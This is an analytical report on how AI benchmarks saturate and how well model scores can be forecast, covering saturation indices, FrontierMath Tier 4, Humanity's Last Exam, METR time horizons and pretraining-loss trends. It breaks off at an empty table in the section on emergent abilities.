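By one definition, a benchmark is saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest score that seems possible. If the scores are that close but well below that maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated. LiveBench, which its organisers update regularly, is an example of stagnation. Its five best models scored around 79 per cent and were about one point apart.

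Scores can stagnate because models share a weakness, because chance errors hide real differences between them, or because mistakes in the answer key mark correct answers wrong. A stagnated benchmark can become useful again if a new kind of model arrives, as happened when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. That can't happen on MATH-500, because the best model had only about four problems left to solve.

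Scores can also bunch together near zero. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, the best model solved two or three problems, or about 5 per cent. A developer could learn from such scores that the problems were very hard, but not which of two weak models was better at mathematics.

A model can score near a suite's ceiling and still be unreliable, so saturation isn't the same as mastery. On Humanity's First Exam, the five best models all scored near the ceiling on single attempts, but scored between 80.5 and 92.4 per cent when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success. The stricter scoring rule widened the spread from 2 points to 12 without any new questions. Other organisers could keep a suite useful for longer in the same way, though repeated attempts cost more to run.

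Sometimes all the leading models get close to the maximum score because they really can do the task. Akhtar and colleagues reasonably count that as progress. For a developer who cares about the task, it is useful to know that the models can do it, even if the test can no longer rank them.

### How to measure saturation

Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the chance error in that gap. If the two models get shares *s*₁ and *s*₅ of the items right, and the benchmark has *n* items, the standard error of the gap is

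SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

The gap divided by its standard error gives *R*, and the saturation index *S* follows from it:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

*S* is close to 1 when the gap is tiny compared with the error, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. In the study, saturation counts as high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

Suppose the best model scores 90 per cent on 2,500 items and the fifth scores 86 per cent. The square root of 2,500 is 50, so the standard error is √[(0.09 + 0.1204) / 50], or about 0.065. The gap of 0.04 gives an *R* of about 0.62 and an *S* of about 0.68, just short of high saturation.

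The index divides by the square root of the number of items, whereas the ordinary formula for a standard error divides by the number itself. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated. With the ordinary formula, the standard error in the example would be 0.009, *R* would be 4.4 and *S* would be practically zero. A 4-point lead on 2,500 questions is strong evidence that one model is better at answering questions like these, but under the index it counts as mostly noise.

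Humanity's Last Exam shows the same problem. Its first and fifth models were 11.4 points apart, which gave an *S* of 0.22, or low saturation. However, the index is calculated with an assumed standard error of 9.3 points, so this gap would not be significant at the usual 95 per cent level. With every question counted, the standard error would be about 1.3 points and the gap would be clearly significant.

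The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for deciding whether two models differ. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated it with the full number of items, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the study also sorts benchmarks into five bands, and only 18 per cent stayed in the same band.

### What the 60 benchmarks show

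Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. This suggests that the problem is common, but the exact count depends heavily on the square root in the formula. The count also includes stagnated benchmarks, because the formula doesn't account for how close scores are to the ceiling. For example, LiveBench has an *S* of 0.99, higher than MATH-500's 0.92.

When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the benchmark features together, age and the number of items had the most consistent effects on saturation. Age on its own showed only a modest trend, which was not statistically significant. About 43 per cent of benchmarks less than two years old were highly saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old.

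Part of the effect of size comes from how the index is calculated. If the two models in the example had scored 90 and 86 per cent, *S* would be 0.93 on a test of 100 items and 0.47 on a test of 10,000. Larger tests make small differences easier to detect, so organisers who want a suite to last should collect more items. But the study can't show that larger tests also keep models' scores further apart.

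There was no clear difference in saturation between the 28 benchmarks with fixed choices and the 31 that required models to write their own answers. Using multiple choice to make marking easier may have other drawbacks, but it probably doesn't shorten a suite's useful life by much.

Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated than expert-curated ones, but they were also older. Expert-curated benchmarks were still less saturated at comparable ages, which is some evidence that expertise helps. The comparison is weak evidence about open calls, though, because the study classified BIG-bench Hard as expert-curated, and all its tasks came from BIG-bench's open call.

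The study also counts BIG-bench Hard as unsaturated, although the leading models scored above 90 per cent on it by early 2025. The likely explanation is that developers had stopped reporting their scores. A public leaderboard would then still show a wide spread among older models, and the index would count the test as unsaturated even though developers had abandoned it.

Keeping items private made no difference in this study, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If privacy cut the chance of high saturation from a half to a quarter, at least two of four private benchmarks would still be highly saturated about a quarter of the time. The result therefore gives organisers little reason to publish their items. It is still plausible, because models can get better at a task even when privacy prevents contamination.

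### Humanity's Last Exam

GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam when the exam came out in early 2025, and o1 scored 8.0 per cent. The exam's difficulty filter made these scores artificially low. The few right answers came largely from chance, since a model that failed a question during submission might get it right on another attempt. Phan and colleagues warned that small changes near zero were not strong evidence of progress.

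The filter also exaggerates the first part of the rise. A new model with the same ability as GPT-4o, but different gaps in its knowledge, would have scored higher than GPT-4o because nobody had selected questions that the new model failed.

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would exceed 50 per cent by the end of 2025. In Zhai and colleagues' audit of the exam, the best model released that year, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 40.4 per cent on the original questions. By that measure the forecast was slightly too optimistic, though models could have scored higher in a different set-up, such as one that let them search the web. It was still a good forecast, given that the best models at the time had scored in single figures or a little above.

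The exam already has a successor, although its organisers designed it to be the last academic test of its kind. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have refined it into HLE-Diamond, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) added HLE-Diamond to its combined index of model capabilities in October, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam as a legacy test.

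Claude Opus 5.5 leads on HLE-Diamond with 68 per cent, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 64 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60. The reasoning half of the exam already fails to separate the top two, which both score 78 per cent on it. Opus 5.5 leads only because of the knowledge questions, where it scores 58 per cent to GPT-6 Astra's 50. A developer who saw only the overall scores might wrongly conclude that Opus 5.5 was the better reasoner.

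The scores of 2.7 and 68 per cent come from different sets of questions, so they don't measure a rise on a single test or show what Opus 5.5 would score on the original 2,500 questions.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath's Tier 4 went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in 14 months. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its problems from their own short research projects, and Epoch AI suggested that AI might not solve some of them for decades. Fields Medalist Terence Tao had thought that even the easier Tier 3 might take AI several years. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, according to henry's (2026) report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

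| Model | Tier 4 score (%) | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5 | First |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | First |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 | Second |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2 | Second |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6 | Second |

Epoch AI changed the test twice during this period. In November 2025, it let models use ten times as much text to work on a problem, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

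The repairs explain very little of the rise. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right in the first version, the best model at launch would have solved only about 8 per cent of the sound problems, compared with 5 per cent of all problems. The larger text allowance may have mattered more, since models had increasingly been reaching the old limit. Even so, most of the improvement must come from better models.

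OpenAI's special access to FrontierMath cannot explain it either, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 90.2 per cent without that access. The mathematician Jay Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved problem, also said that Astra's solution was close to his own, whereas earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts.

Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated because models had, between them, solved every problem at least once. Unlike the index, this standard pools many models' attempts, so a test could meet it while one model was still clearly ahead. The difference hardly matters here, because Astra's lead over Fable 5 could easily be luck. Two of the 43 remaining problems are public, which leaves 41 in the main test, each worth 2.4 points. Astra solved 40 and Fable 5 solved 37, a gap of about 7 points. Even with the ordinary formula, the standard error of that gap is about 5 points.

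### Harder tests and moving targets

New benchmarks now "get created and solved with clockwork regularity", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The usual response to saturation is a harder test of the same kind, such as BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Kazemi and colleagues matched each new task to an old one that called for similar reasoning, so the suite still tests roughly the same range of abilities, which a completely new one would not.

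The replacement suite again left models a lot of room to improve. The best general-purpose model scored 9.8 per cent on it, and the best model trained specially for reasoning scored 44.8. But these scores are harmonic means, so very low scores on a few tasks may account for part of the drop from BIG-bench Hard.

FrontierMath's organisers have gone further and adopted problems that no human has solved. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 significant questions posed by Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs, within a fixed budget. Astra solved two, according to henry.

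The questions are unsolved when the test begins, so no solution can leak, and a right answer is valuable in itself. But once somebody publishes a proof, the next model may have seen it. Two models tested a year apart could therefore face quite different challenges, even though the 68 questions haven't changed.

Dynabench, an online platform that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, is meant to avoid saturation by continually adding new test examples. Contributors write examples for a live model and immediately see its answers. They try to find examples that the model gets wrong but other people can answer correctly. Organisers can then train a better model, partly on the examples the old one got wrong, and have contributors test it in another round.

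Humanity's Last Exam used a similar filter, but only to build a fixed set of questions. Dynabench's continuous version should stay difficult for as long as people can find mistakes, and contributors don't have to guess what will be hard for future models. But each round depends on the model that contributors were trying to fool, so a new model that scores 60 per cent on the third round isn't necessarily as good as an old one that scored 60 per cent on the first. The targeted model is also at a disadvantage against any other model tested on the same examples.

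Akhtar and colleagues suggest that continuous updating and broad coverage protect benchmarks from saturation, citing Dynabench and BIG-bench as examples. Neither was among their 60 benchmarks, so this is a plausible idea rather than a finding. LiveBench gives some reason to doubt it, since its leading models' scores still bunched together despite regular updates. New questions can prevent memorisation, but they have to be harder, or at least different in kind, to separate models that did equally well on the old ones.

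### Comparing models across replaced tests

Removing the easiest questions can make the difference between models look larger. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions. Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, leaving 40. On those, GPT-6 Astra scores 72 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61. If both can also solve the 30 easy questions, their scores on the full set would be 84 and 78 per cent. Dropping those questions would then widen the gap from about 6 points to 11, without either model answering any more questions correctly.

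The same happens to a combined index when its organisers replace several tests at once. In the previous version of Artificial Analysis's index, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10 points higher at its maximum reasoning effort than at its lowest. In the new version, the difference is 20 points, so a point on the new index is not the same size as a point on the old one. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, has also grown from 3 points to 12, but some or all of that increase may come from the change in scale.

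Artificial Analysis seems to recognise the problem, because it has launched a separate Progress Index that puts models from different periods on one continuous scale. Epoch AI's combined index has a similar purpose, and Lee puts GPT-6 Astra 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol on it. Any such scale needs results from some models on both the older and the newer tests.

These overlaps work badly if organisers wait until the old test is saturated. Suppose three models score 94, 95 and 96 per cent on an old suite, and 10, 25 and 45 per cent on its replacement. One point on the old suite then corresponds to 15 or 20 points on the new one, so if chance moves an old score by one point, which is quite normal, the analyst's estimate on the new scale will be wrong by that much. The comparison would be much more accurate with models that score 50 to 80 per cent on the old suite, provided at least some of them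 also score well above zero on the new one.

Organisers therefore need to start the replacement while the old suite can still tell the best models apart, and to run a few older models on both. They should also keep each model's answer to every item. If HLE-Diamond reuses some of the original exam's questions unchanged, anyone with the old answers can work out how earlier models did on those questions without rerunning the models, even after their developers have withdrawn them.

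## Predicting the scores of larger models

Developers would like to know how a model will score before they build it. In 2023, Ye and colleagues used BIG-bench's results to test how well one set of scores can predict another.

### Filling in missing BIG-bench results

Each of their 56,143 records lists a model family, the model's number of parameters, a task, the number of solved examples in the prompt, and a score between 0 and 1. The records cover 51 models and 313 subtasks. The researchers hid some of the scores, trained a predictor on the rest, and compared its predictions with what they had hidden. They measured success mainly by *R*², the share of variation explained:

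*R*² = 1 − Σ(predicted − actual)² / Σ(average − actual)²

Perfect predictions give an *R*² of 1, and predictions no better than always guessing the mean of the hidden scores give an *R*² of 0.

The simplest predictor starts from the overall average and adds one fixed amount for the model and another for the task. On randomly hidden scores it reached an *R*² of 0.71. Much of the variation therefore comes from some models being better and some tasks being easier. The best predictors, a small neural network and a method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.95, with a typical error of 5 percentage points. Unlike the simple predictor, they can learn that some tasks improve with size much faster than others.

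Hiding results at random makes the test easy. If the score with two solved examples is missing but the scores with one and three are there, the missing score is easy to guess. Ye and colleagues therefore also hid every result of certain model families on certain tasks, while the predictor still had those families' results on other tasks and other families' results on those tasks. The neural network's *R*² fell to 0.86 in this test.

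That is still good, but *R*² overstates the predictor's skill here because tasks differ so much in difficulty. A predictor can raise its *R*² a lot by capturing obvious differences, such as five-digit multiplication being harder than recognising a proverb. Within a single task, the neural network's rank correlation with the actual results averaged 0.42. If there were no ties, that would mean putting two results in the right order about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

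### Holding out the largest models

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that all of this is interpolation. In a smaller experiment, they tried extrapolation by removing the largest GPT-3 model and predicting all of its scores, and separately did the same for the largest model in Google's PaLM family.

| Hidden results | *R*² | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 0.95 | 5 |
| Scores with three solved examples, from those with fewer | 0.93 | 6 |
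| Unseen pairings of families and tasks | 0.86 | 8 |
| Largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 | 13 |
| Largest PaLM model | 0.15 | 27 |

The PaLM forecast was only slightly more accurate than guessing PaLM's average score for every task. Based on the two figures in the last row, that guess would have had a typical error of 29 points, compared with 27 for the predictor.

PaLM was also the more realistic test because the hidden model, with 540 billion parameters, was larger than any other in the data. The next largest was Gopher, with 280 billion, and the predictor had only two smaller PaLM models to learn from, with 8 and 62 billion. When the researchers hid the largest GPT-3 model, the predictor could still learn from two bigger ones, Gopher and the largest PaLM model.

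The predictor was also hampered by its inputs, which included a model's number of parameters but not the amount of text it was trained on. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words and word fragments). By that estimate, PaLM used about five times as much computation as Gopher, with only twice as many parameters. A predictor with better inputs might have done better, so 0.15 may not be the best achievable result. Still, BIG-bench did badly in the closest thing there is to a direct test of its stated purpose.

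Revealing a small share of the larger model's records improved the predictions substantially. In one version of the experiment, the researchers used 10 per cent of the hidden records only to choose the predictor's settings and decide when to stop training it. *R*² rose from 0.70 to 0.82 for GPT-3 and from 0.15 to 0.57 for PaLM, so the settings that worked best on smaller models were evidently poor for predicting a larger one. When they instead added that 10 per cent to the training data, *R*² reached 0.88 and 0.68. Some of the revealed records probably covered the same task as a record that stayed hidden, but with a different number of solved examples, which would make the hidden score easy to guess.

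A developer with a finished model can run a tenth of the suite and predict the model's scores on the rest, but a forecaster can't do this for a model that doesn't exist yet. The typical error for PaLM is 17 points, which is too large for any decision that depends on one task.

### Choosing a few informative tasks

Ye and colleagues looked for the set of tasks in a suite that would best predict a new model family's scores on all the others. Their simplest successful method drew 5,000 sets at random and kept the one that gave the best predictions, which took about two days on a single graphics card.

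Eight tasks chosen this way were as informative as the 24 in BIG-bench Hard. (The count is 24 because Ye and colleagues count subtasks and had filtered some out.) The eight include multiplying four-digit numbers, keeping track of a chess game, forming the past tense of verbs, and physics.

BIG-bench Hard did surprisingly poorly, and a random set of 16 tasks was just as good. In one comparison, the prediction based on BIG-bench Hard was that a Google model with two billion parameters would beat a model called GPT-3 Large on more tasks than it lost. In the full results, GPT-3 Large won on 30 per cent of tasks and lost on 14 per cent. This is a criticism of developers who treat a score on BIG-bench Hard as a summary of the whole suite, not of Suzgun and colleagues, who didn't design it to stand in for the other tasks.

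Variety mattered a lot. When the researchers grouped tasks whose scores behaved alike and took one from each group, these sets did about as well as the best of 5,000, or better. This supports using open calls, because they bring in varied tasks and an analyst can remove the redundant ones later.

To test ten new models with five different numbers of solved examples, a developer would need 15,650 runs for all 313 subtasks but only 400 for a set of eight. The smaller set makes it practical to test experimental versions during development. Someone still has to run the whole suite on several model families first, because the predictor learns from those results how scores on different tasks are related. It learned from the results of models released between 2020 and 2022, and a new training method could easily improve arithmetic without improving any of the other skills that used to improve with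 it. A developer who relies on a small set should therefore run the full suite from time to time.

### Scores near zero

Ye and colleagues left out subtasks on which every model scored zero. They had little choice, since there is nothing to fit, but forecasters often most want to predict scores on those subtasks.

Scores slightly above zero are hardly better. Analysts often assume that a task's score follows a logistic curve, the same S-shape as Chatbot Arena's formula for predicting votes:

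score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *m*)))

Here *x* is the number of tenfold increases in training computation, *m* is the value of *x* at which the score reaches 50 per cent, and *k* is the steepness of the curve. The next table shows two invented tasks whose scores follow such curves. The largest model tested so far scores 1 per cent on both.

| Computation, compared with the largest tested model | Steep task (%) | Gradual task (%) |
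|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 0.0 | 0.05 |
| One tenth | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| The same | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 50 | 4.5 |
| 100 times | 99 | 18 |
| 1,000 times | 100 | 50 |

If each task has 250 items, the three tested models should get about 0, 0 and 2.5 items right on the steep task, and 0.1, 0.5 and 2.5 on the gradual one. These scores are too close for an analyst to tell the tasks apart, but the next model, with ten times the computation, will solve half of the steep task and hardly any of the gradual one.

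Scores in the middle of the curve are much more useful because they determine the curve more precisely. Suppose a model scores 20 per cent on 250 items, and a larger one with ten times the computation scores 50 per cent. The curve then predicts 80 per cent after another tenfold increase, and chance errors in the two scores give a range of roughly 69 to 88. Both the prediction and the range assume that the curve has the right shape.

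Humanity's Last Exam used a difficulty filter that pushed the best models' scores close to zero. Such a filter makes a suite last longer, but it also makes the first results nearly useless for forecasting. Organisers could keep some easier items of the same kind so that weaker models' scores are also informative. Multiple-choice tasks have the same problem when models score close to what they would get by guessing.

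### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's errors to the computation used to train it. Fitting one usually requires a family of models that differ only in scale, but most families have three to five members, too few to show the shape of a curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found a way to combine models from different families.

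They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They then used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying numbers from which they could reconstruct all eight scores. Three numbers captured about 97 per cent of the variation, and the first alone captured nearly 80 per cent. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

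Within a family of models, the first number rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in computation. Families differ in how much ability they gain from the same amount of computation, but a given level of ability seems to mean much the same in all of them. Ruan and colleagues could therefore put every model on one scale and fit a logistic curve to the models' scores on a harder task.

Their tests included four BIG-bench tasks that other researchers had described as emergent, meaning that the ability seems to appear suddenly in larger models: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the last two, they fitted curves to the results of 47 weaker models and predicted those of 30 stronger ones. For the arithmetic tasks, they fitted the curves to even weaker models, because too many of the 47 could already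 do the arithmetic. The predictions were accurate, and much better than those based on training computation alone. This doesn't contradict the example of the steep and gradual tasks, because dozens of models show the lower end of a curve in far more detail than three do.

The best evidence came in September 2024, when Ruan and colleagues checked the fitted curves they had published in May against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The curves still predicted the scores well. This is much more convincing than a good fit to old data, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to fit models that had not come out. Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from models that scored more than 10 points lower.

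Ruan and colleagues succeeded at an easier task than the one Ye and colleagues failed at. To predict a new model's score on a hard task, they used that model's actual scores on the eight common benchmarks, which is rather like revealing a tenth of PaLM's results. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, an analyst must first predict its benchmark scores from planned computation, and any error there carries over to the prediction for the harder task.

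The method also assumes that benchmark scores reflect ability, so contamination could distort its predictions. It mostly covers models with simple prompting, from before developers began training models to reason at length. But twelve carefully chosen models gave nearly the same accuracy as all 47, so a small research group could apply the method to a new crowdsourced suite.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

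Most of the benchmarks that Ruan and colleagues used are now too easy for leading models. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from different tests, so it can continue a trend after any one test is saturated.

Epoch AI describes the mathematics for a companion index in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). The chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

σ(*aⱼ*(*θᵢ* − *bⱼ*))

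where σ is the logistic curve, *θᵢ* is the model's ability, *bⱼ* is the question's difficulty and *aⱼ* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 per cent when *aⱼ* is 1 and 88 per cent when *aⱼ* is 2. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to match the ECI.

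The same report tests how well such measures can forecast. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date and checked each curve mainly against the following six months. It then moved the date forward and repeated the process. It did this for the ECI, for an index of mathematics tests, for METR's time horizons and for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks.

A single straight line predicted the first three poorly. Two separate lines worked best, one for models trained to reason at length and one for all other models. The reasoning models had started from a higher level and were improving two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line worked best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers hadn't been training for, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data to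 compare.

The result is useful, but it makes forecasting look easier than it was. Epoch AI chose the two-line curve in 2026, when forecasters already knew that reasoning models had changed the trend. A forecaster in early 2024 had no reason to draw a second line and no models to fit it to. The test shows that the trend was fairly steady before and after the change, but not that anyone could have predicted the change. The agreement among the three measures is also weaker support than it seems, because all three draw heavily on mathematics and programming, which are easy to mark.

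A trend in the best available score can also hide differences between companies. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist separates the ECI results by developer. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and because OpenAI was in the lead, the industry's rate doubled too. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up. On this reading, each company sped up once, perhaps by adopting the same training methods at different times, and it would be a mistake to expect a third acceleration because there had been two. The data for each company are sparse, as nostalgebraist says, but the comparison is a good reason to plot developers separately before extrapolating.

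### METR's time horizons

Most people wouldn't know what an index score of 150 means. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has paid outsiders for some of its test tasks, uses a measure that is easier to understand, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of software task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve relating the model's success to the time people took. Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. Its horizon is one hour, the length at which the curve predicts 50 per cent success. The curve is fitted to the logarithm of task length, so one hour is midway between 15 minutes and four hours because it is four times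 the first and a quarter of the second.

METR originally found that the time horizon of the best models doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR also noted at the time that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but this was based on only six models. A later update confirmed the faster growth, with the horizon of recent models doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

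The headline trend still did quite well over short periods. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, all from 2025, reached the predicted task lengths one to three months early. With a doubling time of seven months, this means their horizons were only about 10 to 35 per cent longer than predicted. But if the real doubling time is 3.5 months, a forecast based on seven months is too low by a factor of 3.3 after one year and 11 after two.

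METR itself uses the trend with sensible caution. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR based its safety assessment partly on an aggressive extrapolation over just the next six months, and said it couldn't rule out a break in the trend, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough. In six months, a two-hour horizon would grow to about 3.6 hours at the slower rate and 6.6 at the faster one, and a developer could prepare for both.

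The growth rate is much better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. This is because if METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon doubles and the trend stays the same. The doubling time could be wrong if the error grows with task length, for instance because METR recruited stronger people for harder tasks. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

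Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor may not always make it harder for a model by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through that easier range between 2022, when GPT-3.5's horizon was 36 seconds, and late 2025, when the best OpenAI model's was over two hours. Some of the growth in those years may have come from how little difficulty increases across that range, and not from faster improvement in the models, so extending the trend from that range could overestimate the horizons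 of future models.

Horizons on test tasks may also differ from horizons on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the faster rate. The exact factors don't mean much, because the comparison relies on one estimate derived from another and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Naam argues that the gap is growing. If so, forecasters can't correct for it by adding a fixed delay, and the trend on test tasks is becoming less informative about real work.

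Long tasks are also expensive to test, because someone has to pay people to spend days on them. In a November 2026 METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss

Developers can follow progress without any tasks by measuring pretraining loss. Pretraining is the main stage of training, and the loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. If *p* were always one quarter, the loss would be 1.39. Researchers also express this as a perplexity of 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

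For forecasting, loss has clear attractions. It doesn't need an answer key, it has no long stretch of zeros, and it has followed regular scaling laws:

loss = *c* / *C*^*γ* + *h*

Here *C* is training computation and the other letters are constants. The loss approaches *h*, so each tenfold increase in computation brings a smaller gain than the one before.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed that developers use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analysed the figures, which cover 13 models that OpenAI has trained, from GPT-3.5 onwards. Each model predicted the same held-out set of OpenAI's own code. Until February 2026, the loss fell by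 about 0.022 a year. After that, it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

Extending the old trend line would have greatly underestimated the fall. Over nine months, the old rate gives a fall of about 0.017, while the new rate gives 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. The scaling formula predicts shrinking gains, so it would have done no better without an unusual jump in computation or efficiency.

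Some of the contrast may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that the held-out set is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The tokenization change, which came with GPT-4o in 2024, could make the earlier decline look too flat and so exaggerate the factor of seven, but it can't explain a steep fall that began two years later. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, and that seems right.

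The cause matters more for what happens next. In a comment on *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of research progress and unused computing power at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition, which fits this account. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is used up, and extending the new trend line would give wrong predictions, as extending the old one did.

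The alternative is that training methods are now improving faster and will continue to do so. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of algorithmic breakthroughs is possible as early as 2027, partly because of AI itself. The backlog seems enough to explain the break so far, but a handful of models can't settle the question. The next few models should, because the two explanations imply different scores for them.

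Models with similar losses can have very different test scores, so even a correct forecast of loss would not be enough to predict scores. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, a period in which models improved enormously. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

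The mismatch was reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke its trend but the ECI and METR's own capability index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note about why this happened. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output. A model that reasons at length can make up for weaker word-by-word prediction, so a better predictor may gain less on tests that allow long answers. METR says this idea has been reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports, and it may be wrong. For now, a developer who sees loss falling seven times as fast has good reason to expect a stronger base model, but not to expect test scores to rise seven times as fast.

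## Abilities that appear suddenly and trends that reverse

Pretraining loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on some tasks stay at chance level across several model sizes and then jump. Scores on other tasks get worse as models grow, and some of these later recover. Extending the flat or falling trend would fail to predict the jumps and recoveries.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. (*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that other researchers use the word for any ability that developers didn't deliberately train.) On BIG-bench's arithmetic task, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

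The size at which performance jumps depends on the model as well as the task. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Better training data may explain the difference.

Even a model's own developers can misread a flat trend in its scores. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested a different design. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without that change.

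BIG-bench's organisers devised two measures of how a score changes with model size. Linearity is high when the score improves steadily, and breakthroughness is high when most of the improvement comes in one jump. Both start from the overall improvement *I*, which is the highest score minus the lowest. *I* is given a minus sign if the model with the highest score is smaller than the model with the lowest. A step is the change in score from one model to the next larger one.

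linearity = *I* / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = *I* / √(median of the squared steps)

Two invented tasks show the difference:

| Task | Scores of five models, smallest first (%) | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
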